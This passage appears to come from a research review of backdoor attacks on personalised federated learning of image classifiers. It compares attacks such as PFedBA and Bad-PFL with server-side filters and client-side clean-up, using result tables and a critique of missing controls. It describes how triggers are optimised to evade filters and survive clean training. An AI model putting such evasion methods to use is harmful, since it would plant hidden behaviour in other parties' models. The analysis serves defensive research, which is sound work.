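Lyu and colleagues designed PFedBA so that clean training would strengthen the backdoor instead of diluting it. The attacker optimises the trigger as well as the model, with two aims. Loss alignment favours a trigger that the current model already tends to assign to the target class, so that the attack needs only small parameter changes. Gradient alignment favours a trigger for which training on the backdoor and main tasks would change the parameters in similar directions.

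A small training step on clean data, with learning rate η, changes the loss on triggered images by roughly

−η · (∇L_main · ∇L_backdoor)

This product is zero when the gradients are at a right angle, the case considered earlier. If they point in similar directions, the product is positive, so each clean step also lowers the backdoor's loss. In the worked example, this corresponds to moving a, the point where clean training alone would put the client, from 0 toward the global model's position at 1. With a = 0.8, h = 0.01 and λ = 0.1, the client ends up with 98% of the backdoor, and removing the penalty lowers this only to 80%.

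The alignment is imperfect in practice because the attacker can compute gradients only on the compromised clients' data, and a benign client's gradients will differ from these when the data are non-IID. Clean gradients also shrink as a model converges, so they reinforce the backdoor progressively less.

On CIFAR-10 with no defence, PFedBA reached an ASR of 99.7% on Ditto and 99.4% on pFedMe, about 28 and 14 points above the best ordinary attacks. Ditto's clean accuracy was 91.7% under attack and 91.9% without it. Across ten personalisation methods and four datasets, PFedBA's lowest ASR was 82.7%. Lyu and colleagues also plotted the ASR for each benign client, and all were above 80%, so the high averages do not come from only some of the clients.

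Their ablation gives some idea of which aim matters more:

| Dataset | Method | Full PFedBA (%) | Without gradient alignment (%) | Without loss alignment (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Ditto | 94.6 | 94.7 | 88.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | pFedMe | 98.8 | 98.6 | 23.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ditto | 99.7 | 95.9 | 94.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | pFedMe | 99.4 | 81.4 | 77.6 |

Leaving out gradient alignment, the part of the attack that should make a backdoor survive clean training, made no difference on Fashion-MNIST. On CIFAR-10, gradient alignment added 4 points against Ditto and 18 against pFedMe. Loss alignment mattered at least as much in every case, and without it the attack failed almost completely against pFedMe on Fashion-MNIST.

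Lyu and colleagues reason that if a model trained on clean data already misclassifies triggered images, the attacker hardly needs to alter it. But if the trigger already works on a clean model, the attack needs no backdoor. PFedBA also changes the models, though less than plain poisoning does. On Fashion-MNIST, compromised clients' poisoned models were a distance of 0.26 to 0.53 from the previous clean global model, depending on the personalisation method, compared with 0.29 to 1.06 for plain poisoning.

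The runs without an attack could show how much these changes contribute. Their ASRs on CIFAR-10 were 8.3% for Ditto and 8.0% for pFedMe. If these were measured with PFedBA's optimised trigger, they would be strong evidence that the attack creates a real backdoor. Lyu and colleagues do not specify which trigger they used, but it may well have been an ordinary patch, since an optimised trigger can score far above the floor even without poisoning.

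### Using features that clients already learn

Bad-PFL goes further by basing its trigger on features of the target class itself. Fan and colleagues chose this approach because they concluded from their experiments that personalised models do not readily learn arbitrary patterns such as a chequered patch. If the target class is ship, for example, benign clients with photographs of ships learn to associate such features with ships because this makes their models more accurate. Further training on clean data should preserve the association, since losing it would reduce accuracy.

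The trigger has two parts, which vary from image to image and are too faint for a person to notice. One contains features that the global model associates with the target class, and the other is noise that disrupts the features of the image's true class. Compromised clients also train their copies of the global model on triggered images, as in an ordinary attack.

Fan and colleagues treat the regularisation term as secondary in this account. They expect it to reinforce what clients learn from their own data, and to matter most for clients with few or no images of the target class, such as client 7 in the earlier table, which has only one image of a ship.

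The next table compares each attack with the best ordinary attack from the same set of CIFAR-10 experiments. The two sets used different networks and numbers of rounds, so comparisons within a set are more reliable than comparisons between sets.

| Method | Penalty on the personalised model | Best ordinary attack, PFedBA experiments (%) | PFedBA (%) | Best ordinary attack, Bad-PFL experiments (%) | Bad-PFL (%) |
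|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ditto | Yes | 72.1 | 99.7 | 79.20 | 94.12 |
| pFedMe | Yes | 85.9 | 99.4 | – | – |
| FedProx, Ditto-like version | Yes | – | – | 88.89 | 99.68 |
| SCAFFOLD | No | 56.1 | 99.6 | 99.94 | 99.80 |
| FedBN | No | 61.8 | 98.7 | 59.48 | 82.22 |
| FedRep | No | 73.7 | 99.4 | 28.41 | 97.95 |

Whether a method has a penalty does not predict how well either attack works on it. Bad-PFL did better on FedRep, which has no penalty, than on Ditto, and its weakest result was on FedBN. On CIFAR-100 and SVHN, its ASR was between 94.0% and 99.5% for all six methods tested. But these comparisons cannot show that the attacks would work on Ditto without its penalty, because FedRep and FedBN clients are strongly connected to the shared model in another way: they copy most of their parameters from it.

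Bad-PFL's ASR depends more on the target features than on the disruptive noise. Without the features, it fell to 13.74% on FedBN and 12.82% on FedRep, close to the 10% floor. Without the noise, it was still 68.56% and 79.32%. Weakening the features to a quarter of their usual strength reduced the ASR to 23.1% on FedBN and 54.9% on FedRep, while the same change to the noise left it at 72.8% and 85.4%.

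### Is anything being transferred?

If benign clients learn the trigger's features from their own data, the attacker may not need to plant anything in their models. Bad-PFL's trigger could be an adversarial perturbation, a small change to an input that makes even an untampered model give a wrong answer. A perturbation made for one model often works on similar models, so one made for the global model could also work on the personalised models, which resemble it.

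Fan and colleagues respond to part of this objection. They accept that their disruptive noise is technically similar to a well-known kind of adversarial noise. But they reply that adversarial attacks are used to find weaknesses in a model when it is in use, whereas Bad-PFL is used during training to make the model vulnerable to a backdoor.

The reply describes the attack's purpose and timing, but not how much the poisoned training contributes to the ASR. The difference in timing is also smaller than it appears, because the attacker computes a new trigger for each image after training ends. The reply concerns the noise, but the ablation shows that the target features matter more.

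That ablation's 13% result shows which part of the trigger steers images to the target, but it does not settle the question either, because both explanations predict it. An adversarial perturbation aimed at a particular class would also fail without the part that steers images towards that class.

Other results make the perturbation explanation plausible. Fan and colleagues suggest that Bad-PFL does worse on FedBN because private normalisation layers lead compromised and benign clients to learn different features, so the trigger matches the benign models less well. A perturbation that depends on similarity between models would also be expected to do worse there. *Towards Robust Personalized Federated Learning* reports that personalised methods are more vulnerable than centralised training to adversarial examples made on another model. A malicious client can use its own model to craft examples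 that fool other clients' models.

Fan and colleagues also trained a new ResNet-10 on CIFAR-10 after adding disruptive noise to the training images of the target class, and accuracy on that class fell from 80.3% to 6.7%. When they added the generated target features as well, accuracy recovered to 39.1%. They conclude that the generated patterns contain real features of the class. If so, even a network outside the attacked federation can use the information in them. However, the noise and the generated features, which together form the trigger, had the same sign at only about 26% of pixels, so some of the recovery may have come from one cancelling the other. The experiment also measured accuracy on ordinary test images, not the trigger's ASR.

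The evidence is mixed on whether the amount of poisoning matters. With ten compromised clients, Bad-PFL's ASR on FedRep fell from 99.2% with 50 clients in total to 85.9% with 200. When compromised clients always made up 10% of the total, it stayed between 97.3% and 98.5%. This suggests that poisoning contributes to the attack's success, although more compromised clients also give the attacker more data for building the trigger. Yet Bad-PFL reached 94.0% with one compromised client among 100, presumably also on FedRep, which is hard to reconcile with 85.9% for ten among 200.

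### The missing controls

Fan and colleagues do not report testing Bad-PFL's trigger on models from a federation without poisoning, or running Bad-PFL without the regularisation term. They did remove the term for two ordinary attacks, Neurotoxin and PGD, and their check on models that had never been attacked covered only those two.

To test the trigger without poisoning, the attacker would receive the global model and build the trigger as usual, but all clients would upload honest updates. To test it without the penalty, Ditto's clients would train their personalised models alone. The two changes are most informative in combination, because three explanations make different predictions:

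| Run on Ditto | The penalty carries a planted backdoor | The penalty makes models similar enough for a perturbation to work | Clients learn the features without help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning, usual penalty | High ASR | High ASR | High ASR |
| No poisoning, usual penalty | Low | High | High |
| Poisoning, no penalty | Low | Low | High |
| No poisoning, no penalty | Low | Low | High |

If only the penalty were removed, a fall in ASR could mean either that the penalty had transferred a backdoor to the personalised models, or that those models had become too different from the global model for a perturbation to work on them. The run with the usual penalty but no poisoning distinguishes between these explanations.

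Bad-PFL's success could easily come from both poisoning and features that clean models already use. If the ASR were 60% without poisoning and 94% with it, for instance, those features would account for most of the success and poisoning would add the rest. This is a reasonable guess because Dao and colleagues measured 60% before any poisoning, but they studied a different attack on a global model. Until someone runs the controls, it remains unknown how much of Bad-PFL's 94.12% ASR on Ditto is due to transfer.

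Researchers could test this with less compute by using existing runs to compare benign clients that have many images of the target class with those that have none. If clients learn the features mainly from their own data, the trigger should work better on the first group. If they learn them mainly through the penalty, the gap should be smaller. The comparison would need care because a client that rarely sees a class also rarely predicts it, with or without a trigger.

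Cutting the link to the global model keeps out a planted backdoor. But if a client's own clean data make its model respond to the trigger, neither cutting that link nor catching every poisoned update at the server would protect it.

### A trigger in the frequency domain

*DCInject* changes the trigger so that it covers the whole image. Any image is a sum of waves of different frequencies, and the zero-frequency part, called the DC component, corresponds to average brightness. The attack removes some of this component and adds random noise. The paper argues that personalisation weakens a model's response to local patterns such as patches but preserves its response to image-wide properties.

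The attack has a basic version and an adaptive one that adjusts the noise to the image. The paper compares them with Bad-PFL and a plain BadNet patch on four datasets, including GTSRB, a set of photographs of traffic signs:

| Dataset | DCInject, basic (%) | DCInject, adaptive (%) | Bad-PFL (%) | BadNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.54 | 96.83 | 91.59 | 94.91 |
| CIFAR-100 | 94.27 | 96.76 | 98.18 | 92.24 |
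| SVHN | 99.53 | 99.38 | 99.22 | 97.80 |
| GTSRB | 100.00 | 100.00 | 99.21 | 94.77 |

All of these results are for FedBN. The paper's conclusion refers to several personalisation algorithms, but the paper gives no separate results for them and none for a method with a distance penalty. Whether the attack depends on regularisation is therefore untested.

The table also gives little support to the paper's explanation of why the trigger survives. On CIFAR-10, the adaptive version beat BadNet by only two points, with standard deviations of 2.4 and 3.7 points. If personalisation had disrupted local patterns much more than image-wide ones, BadNet should have done far worse. Almost any backdoor seems to have survived FedBN in this set-up, so a better trigger could improve the results only slightly.

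The adaptive version's ASR also barely changed with the similarity of the clients' data, staying between 95.9% and 97.2% as α rose from 0.1 to 10. In experiments by Fan and colleagues, ordinary attacks on FedBN did much better when clients were similar. The frequency-domain trigger could explain the stability, but showing that would require testing BadNet over the same range of α.

### Backdoors that travel by other routes

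Some personalised systems do not penalise the distance between parameters, and attacks on them use whatever the clients share instead. Lai, Phan and colleagues (2022), in *How to Backdoor HyperNetwork in Personalized Federated Learning?*, attacked systems in which the server keeps a hypernetwork, a neural network that takes a description of each client and generates the parameters of that client's model.

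In the HNTroj attack, compromised clients send consistent malicious gradients throughout training, which steer the hypernetwork toward giving every client a backdoored model. HNTroj outperformed data poisoning and model replacement, even with modest numbers of compromised clients. The backdoor reaches clients in the parameters that the hypernetwork generates, so there is no regularisation penalty to weaken. Lyu and colleagues consider this closer to an attack on ordinary federated learning, because clients do not go on to personalise the models they receive.

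Prototype-based learning does have a regularisation term, but it acts on features. A prototype is the average feature vector of a client's images of one class. Clients send their prototypes to the server, which averages them by class and returns the results. Each client then minimises

Lᵢ(θᵢ) + λ · average of ‖φᵢ(x) − P_y‖

where φᵢ(x) is the feature vector that client i's model computes for image x, and P_y is the global prototype of that image's class. The penalty pulls the client's features toward those of other clients, while its parameters can remain quite different.

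This arrangement resists ordinary attacks fairly well. *BAPFL* (Zeng, Lou and colleagues, 2025), not to be confused with BapFL, tested it with 20 clients. On CIFAR-10, neither model replacement nor a split trigger exceeded a 14% success rate, even with 40% of clients compromised. The paper gives two reasons. Poisoned prototypes affect only how a benign model computes features, and its final layer still learns from clean data alone. Some clients also have no images of the target class, so their models have not learned to predict it. Attacks succeeded more often when every client had such images.

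Their own attack works on both sides of the gap between clean and triggered images. Poisoned prototypes draw benign clients' clean features away from those of triggered images, and optimised triggers bring triggered images close to the global prototype of a target class. With two of the 20 clients compromised, the results were:

| Dataset | Split trigger (%) | Split trigger with poisoned prototypes (%) | Optimised triggers with poisoned prototypes (%) |
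|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 38.52 | 62.15 | 87.14 |
| FEMNIST | 11.71 | 60.25 | 87.39 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10.25 | 45.64 | 77.38 |

Poisoning the prototypes added 24 to 49 points, so the feature penalty appears to pass on part of the attack. Optimising the triggers added another 25 to 32 points. The results do not include an optimised trigger with honest prototypes, which would show how well the trigger works on models that have received nothing harmful. A high ASR in that test would be notable because clients in this system exchange no model parameters during training.

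Zeng and colleagues also varied λ from 1 to 5 on MNIST and found that the ASR stayed high, with minor fluctuations. When 40% of clients were compromised, the largest share tested, clean accuracy fell from 97% to 92% over the same range. They did not test λ = 0, where benign clients would ignore the global prototypes and any remaining effect would have to come from the triggers.

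## Do general-purpose backdoor defences protect personalised models?

General-purpose defences stop many ordinary attacks, though mostly in experiments with small networks, and they rarely stop attacks designed for personalised learning. On CIFAR-10, Ditto's personalised models had higher attack success rates (ASRs) with one server-side filter than with no defence. Fine-tuning on clean data at the client removed most of a backdoor's effect in one study and none in another. Neither study fine-tuned complete Ditto or pFedMe models, so it is unclear which result applies to clients that use a regularisation term.

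### Keeping the global model clean

Robust aggregation replaces the server's plain average with a rule that limits the influence of unusual updates. If the rule keeps the backdoor out of the global model, the regularisation term cannot transfer it to the personalised models, and clients can choose the regularisation strength that suits their data.

Multi-Krum scores each update by its distance from its nearest neighbours in the same round and averages only the updates with the best scores. It relies on benign updates lying close together and poisoned ones lying further away. With the trimmed mean, the server sorts the values that clients sent for each parameter, drops a few of the largest and smallest, and averages the rest. The median keeps only the middle value. Clipping keeps every update but shrinks the large ones, which mainly counters model replacement. FLAME groups updates by direction,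 discards those outside the main group, clips the rest to their median size and adds random noise to the result.

Lyu and colleagues tested three of these rules with Ditto in 2024. The next table groups the same four ordinary attacks as before (plain poisoning, PGD, Neurotoxin and CerP). The last column gives clean accuracy in runs without an attack, which shows how much the defence alone reduces accuracy.

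| Dataset | Server's rule | Four ordinary attacks, ASR (%) | Model replacement, ASR (%) | PFedBA, ASR (%) | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Plain average | 38.3–51.6 | 10.8 | 94.6 | 91.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Multi-Krum | 9.6–10.7 | 10.5 | 97.4 | 91.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Trimmed mean | 17.0–27.7 | 10.6 | 95.6 | 91.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST | FLAME | 9.3–10.6 | 10.6 | 95.9 | 91.6 |
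| N-BaIoT | Plain average | 92.3–99.9 | 32.8 | 100 | 90.7 |
| N-BaIoT | Multi-Krum | 2.1–83.6 | 2.0 | 100 | 90.9 |
| N-BaIoT | Trimmed mean | 43.4–78.6 | 2.8 | 100 | 90.7 |
| N-BaIoT | FLAME | 4.5–11.1 | 4.5 | 100 | 88.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Plain average | 60.0–72.1 | 54.3 | 99.7 | 91.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Multi-Krum | 20.5–61.9 | 7.6 | 98.2 | 91.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | Trimmed mean | 16.8–54.7 | 7.3 | 99.1 | 91.3 |
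| CIFAR-10 | FLAME | 87.2–97.4 | 6.3 | 100 | 87.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | Plain average | 84.9–96.9 | 41.8 | 100 | 78.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | Multi-Krum | 39.4–98.9 | 1.2 | 99.9 | 76.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | Trimmed mean | 64.5–98.1 | 1.1 | 99.9 | 77.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | FLAME | 89.6–94.0 | 1.7 | 99.9 | 66.6 |

On Fashion-MNIST, Multi-Krum and FLAME kept the success rate of every ordinary attack near the 10% floor, but those attacks were fairly weak even without a defence. FLAME's result on N-BaIoT is more impressive because it cut attack success rates from over 90% to 11% or less. On the same dataset, Multi-Krum reduced PGD's success rate from 99.9% to 2.1%, but CerP still reached 83.6%.

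None of the rules had much effect on PFedBA. On Fashion-MNIST, its ASR was 97.4% under Multi-Krum, slightly higher than under plain averaging. Its trigger needs only small changes to the model, so the poisoned updates look much like benign ones. Lyu and colleagues also tested it against FLTrust, in which the server weights updates by their similarity to a model trained on its own clean data, and FedRecover, which tries to rebuild a clean global model from stored updates. On CIFAR-10, the attack's ASR against models personalised with Ditto was still 92.6% under FLTrust and 96.5% under FedRecover.

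FLCert, another defence, trains many global models on different groups of clients and takes a majority vote. It is poorly suited to personalised learning because each client would have to personalise every global model. FLCert's original setup had 500 global models and 1,000 clients, which would require 500,000 personalised models.

### When a filter helps the attacker

On CIFAR-10, FLAME stopped model replacement but made every other attack more successful. With Ditto, the attack success rate rose from 60.2% to 87.2% for plain poisoning and from 72.1% to 97.4% for PGD. Lyu and colleagues do not explain the increase.

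The 2025 benchmark by Dao and colleagues suggests a reason, although it covers only global models. With a fixed patch as the trigger, FLAME raised the global model's ASR on CIFAR-10 from 58.2% to 84.2%, much like the increase with Ditto. FLAME discarded only 11.5% of the updates from compromised clients, and these made up only 4.1% of all the updates it discarded. Discarding updates at random would have made that share about 15%, because in rounds with at least one compromised client, about 1.5 of the ten updates are compromised on average.

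These figures imply that FLAME discarded about four updates in each such round, almost all of them benign. The compromised share of the remaining updates would have risen from about 15% to about 23%. Removing mostly benign updates gives the attacker more weight in the average, and Ditto's penalty then pulls each client's personalised model toward a more thoroughly backdoored global model.

Non-IID data make this mistake likely. When clients hold very different mixes of classes, honest training moves their models in different directions, so any of their updates can look like an outlier. But a compromised client trains mostly on ordinary images with correct labels, and PGD keeps its update small. Filtering may also harm honest clients with unusual data. If a filter repeatedly rejects such a client's updates, the global model learns little from them, yet the penalty still pulls the client's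 own model toward the global model.

Skew cannot be the whole explanation, because the filters did better on Fashion-MNIST and N-BaIoT (α = 0.1) than on the less skewed CIFAR datasets (α = 0.5). The experiments used small networks for the first two datasets and ResNets for the CIFAR datasets. In a larger network, small differences between benign updates add up over many more parameters and could hide a poisoned update. Testing this would require changing the network while keeping the dataset and skew fixed.

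The results for pFedMe also differ from those for Ditto. On CIFAR-10, FLAME lowered the ASR of plain poisoning on pFedMe from 83.2 to 27.3%, but it also reduced clean accuracy without an attack from 87.1 to 78.3%. Multi-Krum had much less effect on pFedMe than on Ditto, and the four ordinary attacks still had ASRs of 66 to 89%. A rule that works with one regularised method may therefore fail with another, even on the same data.

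### Robust aggregation with partial sharing

Fan and colleagues tested server-side defences only with FedBN and FedRep. Their fourth rule, Sign, uses only the direction in which each parameter should change and ignores the size of the change. These are their 2025 results on CIFAR-10:

| Method | Attack | Plain average, ASR (%) | Clipping, ASR (%) | Multi-Krum, ASR (%) | Median, ASR (%) | Sign, ASR (%) |
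|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedBN | Neurotoxin | 59.48 | 54.93 | 38.97 | 53.82 | 20.03 |
| FedBN | PGD | 54.81 | 94.34 | 73.47 | 64.01 | 14.94 |
| FedBN | Bad-PFL | 82.22 | 82.66 | 80.28 | 50.52 | 24.13 |
| FedRep | Neurotoxin | 28.41 | 20.40 | 27.18 | 23.41 | 19.15 |
| FedRep | PGD | 20.25 | 17.59 | 18.45 | 16.64 | 10.90 |
| FedRep | Bad-PFL | 97.95 | 97.28 | 96.15 | 77.21 | 20.32 |

Sign has the lowest ASR in every row, but it reduced clean accuracy from about 80% to between 31 and 37%, so the models were of little use. Fan and colleagues consider the median the best of the four. It lowered accuracy by roughly 6 to 11 points in these runs, and Bad-PFL still had an ASR of 50.5% on FedBN and 77.2% on FedRep.

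PGD did better on FedBN under three of the rules than under plain averaging, and its ASR was almost 40 points higher under clipping. Fan and colleagues set both the limit on the size of PGD's update and the clipping threshold to 1. If clipping applies to the size of the whole update, as it usually does, PGD's updates pass unchanged while larger benign updates shrink, which increases the attacker's influence. However, they describe the threshold as a limit on each parameter, and a limit of 1 per parameter is so loose that it should change very little. Another run with the threshold well below PGD's limit would help show whether the choice of threshold explains the rise.

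Multi-Krum's loss of accuracy is also puzzling. It was about 7 to 18 points in these runs but less than two points in the 2024 experiments on Ditto. Fan and colleagues write that their version keeps the five updates with the "highest distance scores", which, taken literally, would keep the outliers and discard the ordinary updates. This may be a slip in the description, but their Multi-Krum figures need checking against the code before anyone relies on them.

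Tests on global models partly agree with the personalised results. In 2023, Qin and colleagues found that Multi-Krum preserved accuracy under federated averaging but failed to stop the Blended attack, while stronger clipping and added noise worked only when they significantly reduced accuracy. Dao and colleagues got much better results from Multi-Krum against a fixed patch, cutting ASR from 58.2% to 12.2%, but they told the server how many updates in each round were malicious, which a real server would not know. Even with this information, IBA, an attack with an optimised trigger, reached 100% ASR.

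The trimmed mean produced conflicting results. It lowered the ASR of plain poisoning on Ditto from 60.2% to 16.8% in the 2024 study, but raised the ASR of a fixed patch on the global model from 58.2% to 82.6% in the 2025 benchmark. Dao and colleagues began their attack only after the global model had converged, and the two studies also used different triggers and amounts of poison. Without global-model figures from the Ditto runs, we cannot tell whether the trimmed mean kept the backdoor out of the global model or Ditto's clients had not yet acquired it.

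### Fine-tuning after federated learning

A client can also try to clean its own model. The simplest method is fine-tuning, in which the client keeps training on its own clean data, without any penalty, after federated learning has ended. This takes little compute, and the client doesn't need to know the trigger.

The two main tests gave opposite results. Qin and colleagues found that the Blended trigger survived 50 passes over a client's data, but Fan and colleagues found that 45 steps cut Neurotoxin's ASR on FedBN from 59.48% to 18.35%. After correction for the 10% floor, the share of eligible images that the trigger diverted fell from 55% to 9%, while clean accuracy rose by about two points.

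The small share of poisoned data in the study by Qin and colleagues may explain the difference, as they suggest. They cite earlier evidence that fine-tuning struggles against backdoors planted with few poisoned examples, and only 0.55% of their training images had the trigger. In the experiments by Fan and colleagues, a tenth of the clients gave the backdoor a weight of 0.2, so it had about 2% of the total training weight. A shortage of clean images isn't the reason, because both studies gave each client about 500.

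The difference in learning rate explains less than it seems to. Qin and colleagues list a rate of 0.01 for fine-tuning, while Fan and colleagues normally train at 0.1. But multiplying steps by learning rate gives about 7.5 for 50 passes of about 15 steps at 0.01, compared with 4.5 for 45 steps at 0.1. By this measure, the clients whose backdoor survived trained more.

In the worked example, 750 steps at a learning rate of 0.01 leave 93% of a backdoor in a direction that clean data barely constrain (curvature h = 0.01). The earlier figure of 47% assumed a learning rate of 0.1. If ASR were proportional to the share of the backdoor that remains, the fall in Neurotoxin's ASR on FedBN would require an h of about 0.4. At that curvature, the longer fine-tuning by Qin and colleagues should have left only 5% of the backdoor. The two backdoors therefore probably differed in how strongly clean data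 opposed them.

The kind of model may also matter, because Qin and colleagues fine-tuned a complete global model, whereas FedBN's private layers had already blocked part of Neurotoxin's effect. Many triggered images may already have been close to being classified correctly, so weakening the backdoor slightly could have corrected their predictions. The studies also used different networks and triggers. Fine-tuning both the global model and the personalised models from one attacked run would remove most of these differences.

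Fine-tuning barely weakened Bad-PFL. After 45 steps, its attack success rate was still 80.1% on FedBN and 97.0% on FedRep. If its trigger relies on features that models learn from clean images, more training on clean images is unlikely to remove the backdoor.

In the closest test for Ditto, Qin and colleagues fine-tuned only the final layer. The ASR did not fall for either trigger on either network. With ResNet-18, for example, BadNet's ASR went from 85.1% to 86.2% and Blended's from 95.6% to 95.7%, while clean accuracy fell by about two percentage points. This provides little evidence about the effect of fine-tuning the complete model, because the layers that recognise the trigger stayed the same. Neither Qin and colleagues nor Fan and colleagues report fine-tuning complete Ditto or pFedMe personalised models.

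For a Ditto client, such fine-tuning would mean removing the penalty at the end of training instead of at the beginning. With h = 0.01 and λ = 0.1, the worked example predicts that a client that never had the penalty has none of the backdoor, but one that removes the penalty after training still has 87% after 45 steps at a rate of 0.1, down from 91%. The fall to about 10% in the ablation by Fan and colleagues therefore does not mean that a client can remove an existing backdoor by switching the penalty off.

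### Dilution during federated learning

A backdoor can also fade while federated learning continues, if the server selects compromised clients only rarely. Fan and colleagues tested this by changing the number of compromised clients. With IID data, these were the ASRs:

| Compromised clients out of 100 | Neurotoxin on FedBN (%) | Neurotoxin on FedRep (%) | PGD on FedBN (%) | PGD on FedRep (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
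| 1 | 68.4 | 75.3 | 84.8 | 76.9 |
| 5 | 84.6 | 88.7 | 92.5 | 88.4 |
| 10 | 92.1 | 95.3 | 94.0 | 95.2 |
| 15 | 96.0 | 98.3 | 94.8 | 98.4 |

Reducing the number of compromised clients from ten to one lowered Neurotoxin's attack success rate (ASR) on FedBN by 24 points with IID data and by nearly 50% with non-IID data. Fan and colleagues explain that when clients have similar data, a compromised client's model also suits the other clients, so benign training leaves its parameters largely unchanged. When data differ, benign clients change more of those parameters and overwrite more of the backdoor.

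However, the test mixes two effects. One compromised client takes part about once every ten rounds, so the backdoor has longer to fade between poisoned updates, but the attacker also sends only about 100 of them in 1,000 rounds instead of 1,000. Either effect could explain a lower ASR. Keeping the number of poisoned updates fixed and changing only their spacing would separate the two.

Dao and colleagues measured fading more directly by stopping the attack and continuing to train the global model on clean updates. Under plain averaging on CIFAR-10, the ASR of a fixed patch stayed above 50% for 263 of the 300 remaining rounds. Fading depended strongly on the server's learning rate, which controls how far each round moves the global model. A higher rate let the attacker plant the backdoor faster, but the backdoor also faded faster once the attack stopped.

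Once dilution has removed the backdoor from the global model, a Ditto client's penalty pulls its personalised model away from the backdoor instead of towards it. In the worked example, a client with h = 0.01 and λ = 0.1 starts with 91% of the backdoor. After ten sessions of 15 steps with a clean global model, this falls to 17%. If the client had dropped the penalty and trained alone, it would still have 78%. A client should therefore keep the penalty only if it trusts the server's clean-up.

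### Finding the trigger or retraining the model

More elaborate client-side defences also begin with a few clean images. For each class, Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest pattern that makes the model assign clean images to that class. An unusually small pattern for one class suggests a backdoor, and the client can then remove the neurons that respond to the pattern or train the model to ignore it. Neural attention distillation (NAD) fine-tunes a copy of the model on clean data and uses it as a teacher, training the original to focus on the same parts of an image.

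Lyu and colleagues tried both with Ditto and pFedMe on two datasets in 2024, which makes these the most direct tests of a client-side clean-up on regularised models:

| Dataset | Method | Defence | Four ordinary attacks, ASR (%) | PFedBA, ASR (%) | Clean accuracy without attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Ditto | None | 38.3–51.6 | 94.6 | 91.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Ditto | Neural Cleanse | 19.2–29.6 | 74.7 | 89.7 |
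| Fashion-MNIST | Ditto | NAD | 26.9–55.4 | 88.4 | 92.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | pFedMe | None | 19.0–28.6 | 98.8 | 89.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST | pFedMe | Neural Cleanse | 11.2–12.2 | 72.4 | 86.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | pFedMe | NAD | 11.9–19.0 | 72.5 | 85.2 |
| N-BaIoT | Ditto | None | 92.3–99.9 | 100 | 90.7 |
| N-BaIoT | Ditto | Neural Cleanse | 19.0–33.6 | 90.1 | 90.7 |
| N-BaIoT | Ditto | NAD | 55.4–89.6 | 95.1 | 90.3 |
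| N-BaIoT | pFedMe | None | 74.2–99.3 | 99.5 | 89.8 |
| N-BaIoT | pFedMe | Neural Cleanse | 13.4–20.7 | 70.2 | 87.1 |
| N-BaIoT | pFedMe | NAD | 17.6–39.9 | 71.4 | 87.6 |

Neural Cleanse worked well against ordinary attacks, including the very successful ones on N-BaIoT. It lowered Ditto's accuracy by at most about two points and pFedMe's by three to four. NAD was less reliable. On Ditto with Fashion-MNIST, it had no effect on Neurotoxin, and CerP's ASR was nine points higher with NAD than without it. Both defences weakened PFedBA somewhat, but its ASR never fell below 70%.

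I-BAU takes a different approach. It repeatedly searches for a perturbation that fools the model on many images, then trains the model to classify the perturbed images correctly. Fan and colleagues compared it with NAD and fine-tuning in 2025:

| Method | Attack | Before (%) | NAD (%) | I-BAU (%) | Fine-tuning, 45 steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedBN | Neurotoxin | 59.48 | 52.35 | 50.54 | 18.35 |
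| FedBN | Bad-PFL | 82.22 | 76.24 | 75.15 | 80.12 |
| FedRep | Neurotoxin | 28.41 | 25.86 | 12.36 | 16.24 |
| FedRep | Bad-PFL | 97.95 | 86.25 | 76.58 | 97.01 |

Plain fine-tuning beat both specialised defences, NAD and I-BAU, against Neurotoxin on FedBN. It also raised clean accuracy by one to two points, whereas NAD lowered it by about four to five and I-BAU by one to three. I-BAU did best on FedRep and had the largest effect on Bad-PFL, perhaps because it trains the model against perturbations like the ones Bad-PFL adds to images. Even so, Bad-PFL's ASR remained above 75%.

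BAERASER reconstructs the trigger, then trains the model to forget it. Fan and colleagues tested it only on FedRep, where attack success rates after the defence were 13.1% for Neurotoxin, 31.9% for PFedBA and 91.5% for Bad-PFL. They attribute the gap between PFedBA and Bad-PFL to PFedBA's fixed trigger, which is easier to reconstruct than Bad-PFL's varying one. Clean accuracy after the defence was about 78 to 80%.

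PFedBA's result looks better for the defender than the 2024 results, in which PFedBA kept an ASR of 77.3% on FedRep after Neural Cleanse. The datasets and networks differed, so BAERASER may not be the better defence. Fan and colleagues also found that Neural Cleanse could at least detect PFedBA. The anomaly index, which measures how much a class stands out, was 4.9 for PFedBA's target class and averaged 1.9 for the other classes. Neurotoxin had an index of 5.8 on FedRep, although its trigger worked on only a fifth of the eligible images. Bad-PFL hardly stood out, with an index of 2.2. A client may therefore be able to detect a backdoor it can't remove, and stop using the model.

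### Defending at both ends

Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hammer and Anvil*, argue that server-side defences and later clean-up have complementary weaknesses. They measure an attack by δ, the distance between the average benign update and the average poisoned one. Outlier filters and robust averages remove backdoors with a δ above a threshold δ₁, while fine-tuning on clean data removes those with a δ below another threshold, δ₂. If δ₂ is smaller than δ₁, an attacker can try to evade both kinds of defence by keeping δ between the two thresholds.

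In tests, an attacker who knew the defence and saw every benign update before sending its own broke 13 existing defences with at most four compromised clients out of 20, and some with only one. Three combinations of a server-side filter with fine-tuning withstood every attack tested. All of these tests were on global models.

Personalised learning already has something like the second defence, because each client trains on clean data, but that may not be enough. According to this theory, PFedBA should be easy to remove because it makes only small parameter changes, but Lyu and colleagues found that it survived both robust aggregation and client-side clean-up. The theory assumes that training on clean data moves a model toward one without a backdoor, but PFedBA chooses its trigger so that clean training supports the backdoor. Bad-PFL's trigger may work even on a clean model.

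The combined defence also needs clean data at the server. Fenaux and colleagues use 2,000 images for CIFAR-10, 4% of the training set. Dao and colleagues rule out such data because it conflicts with the privacy that federated learning is meant to provide. Clients could do the fine-tuning themselves, but in the usual CIFAR-10 set-up each has only about 500 images, often with almost none from several classes.

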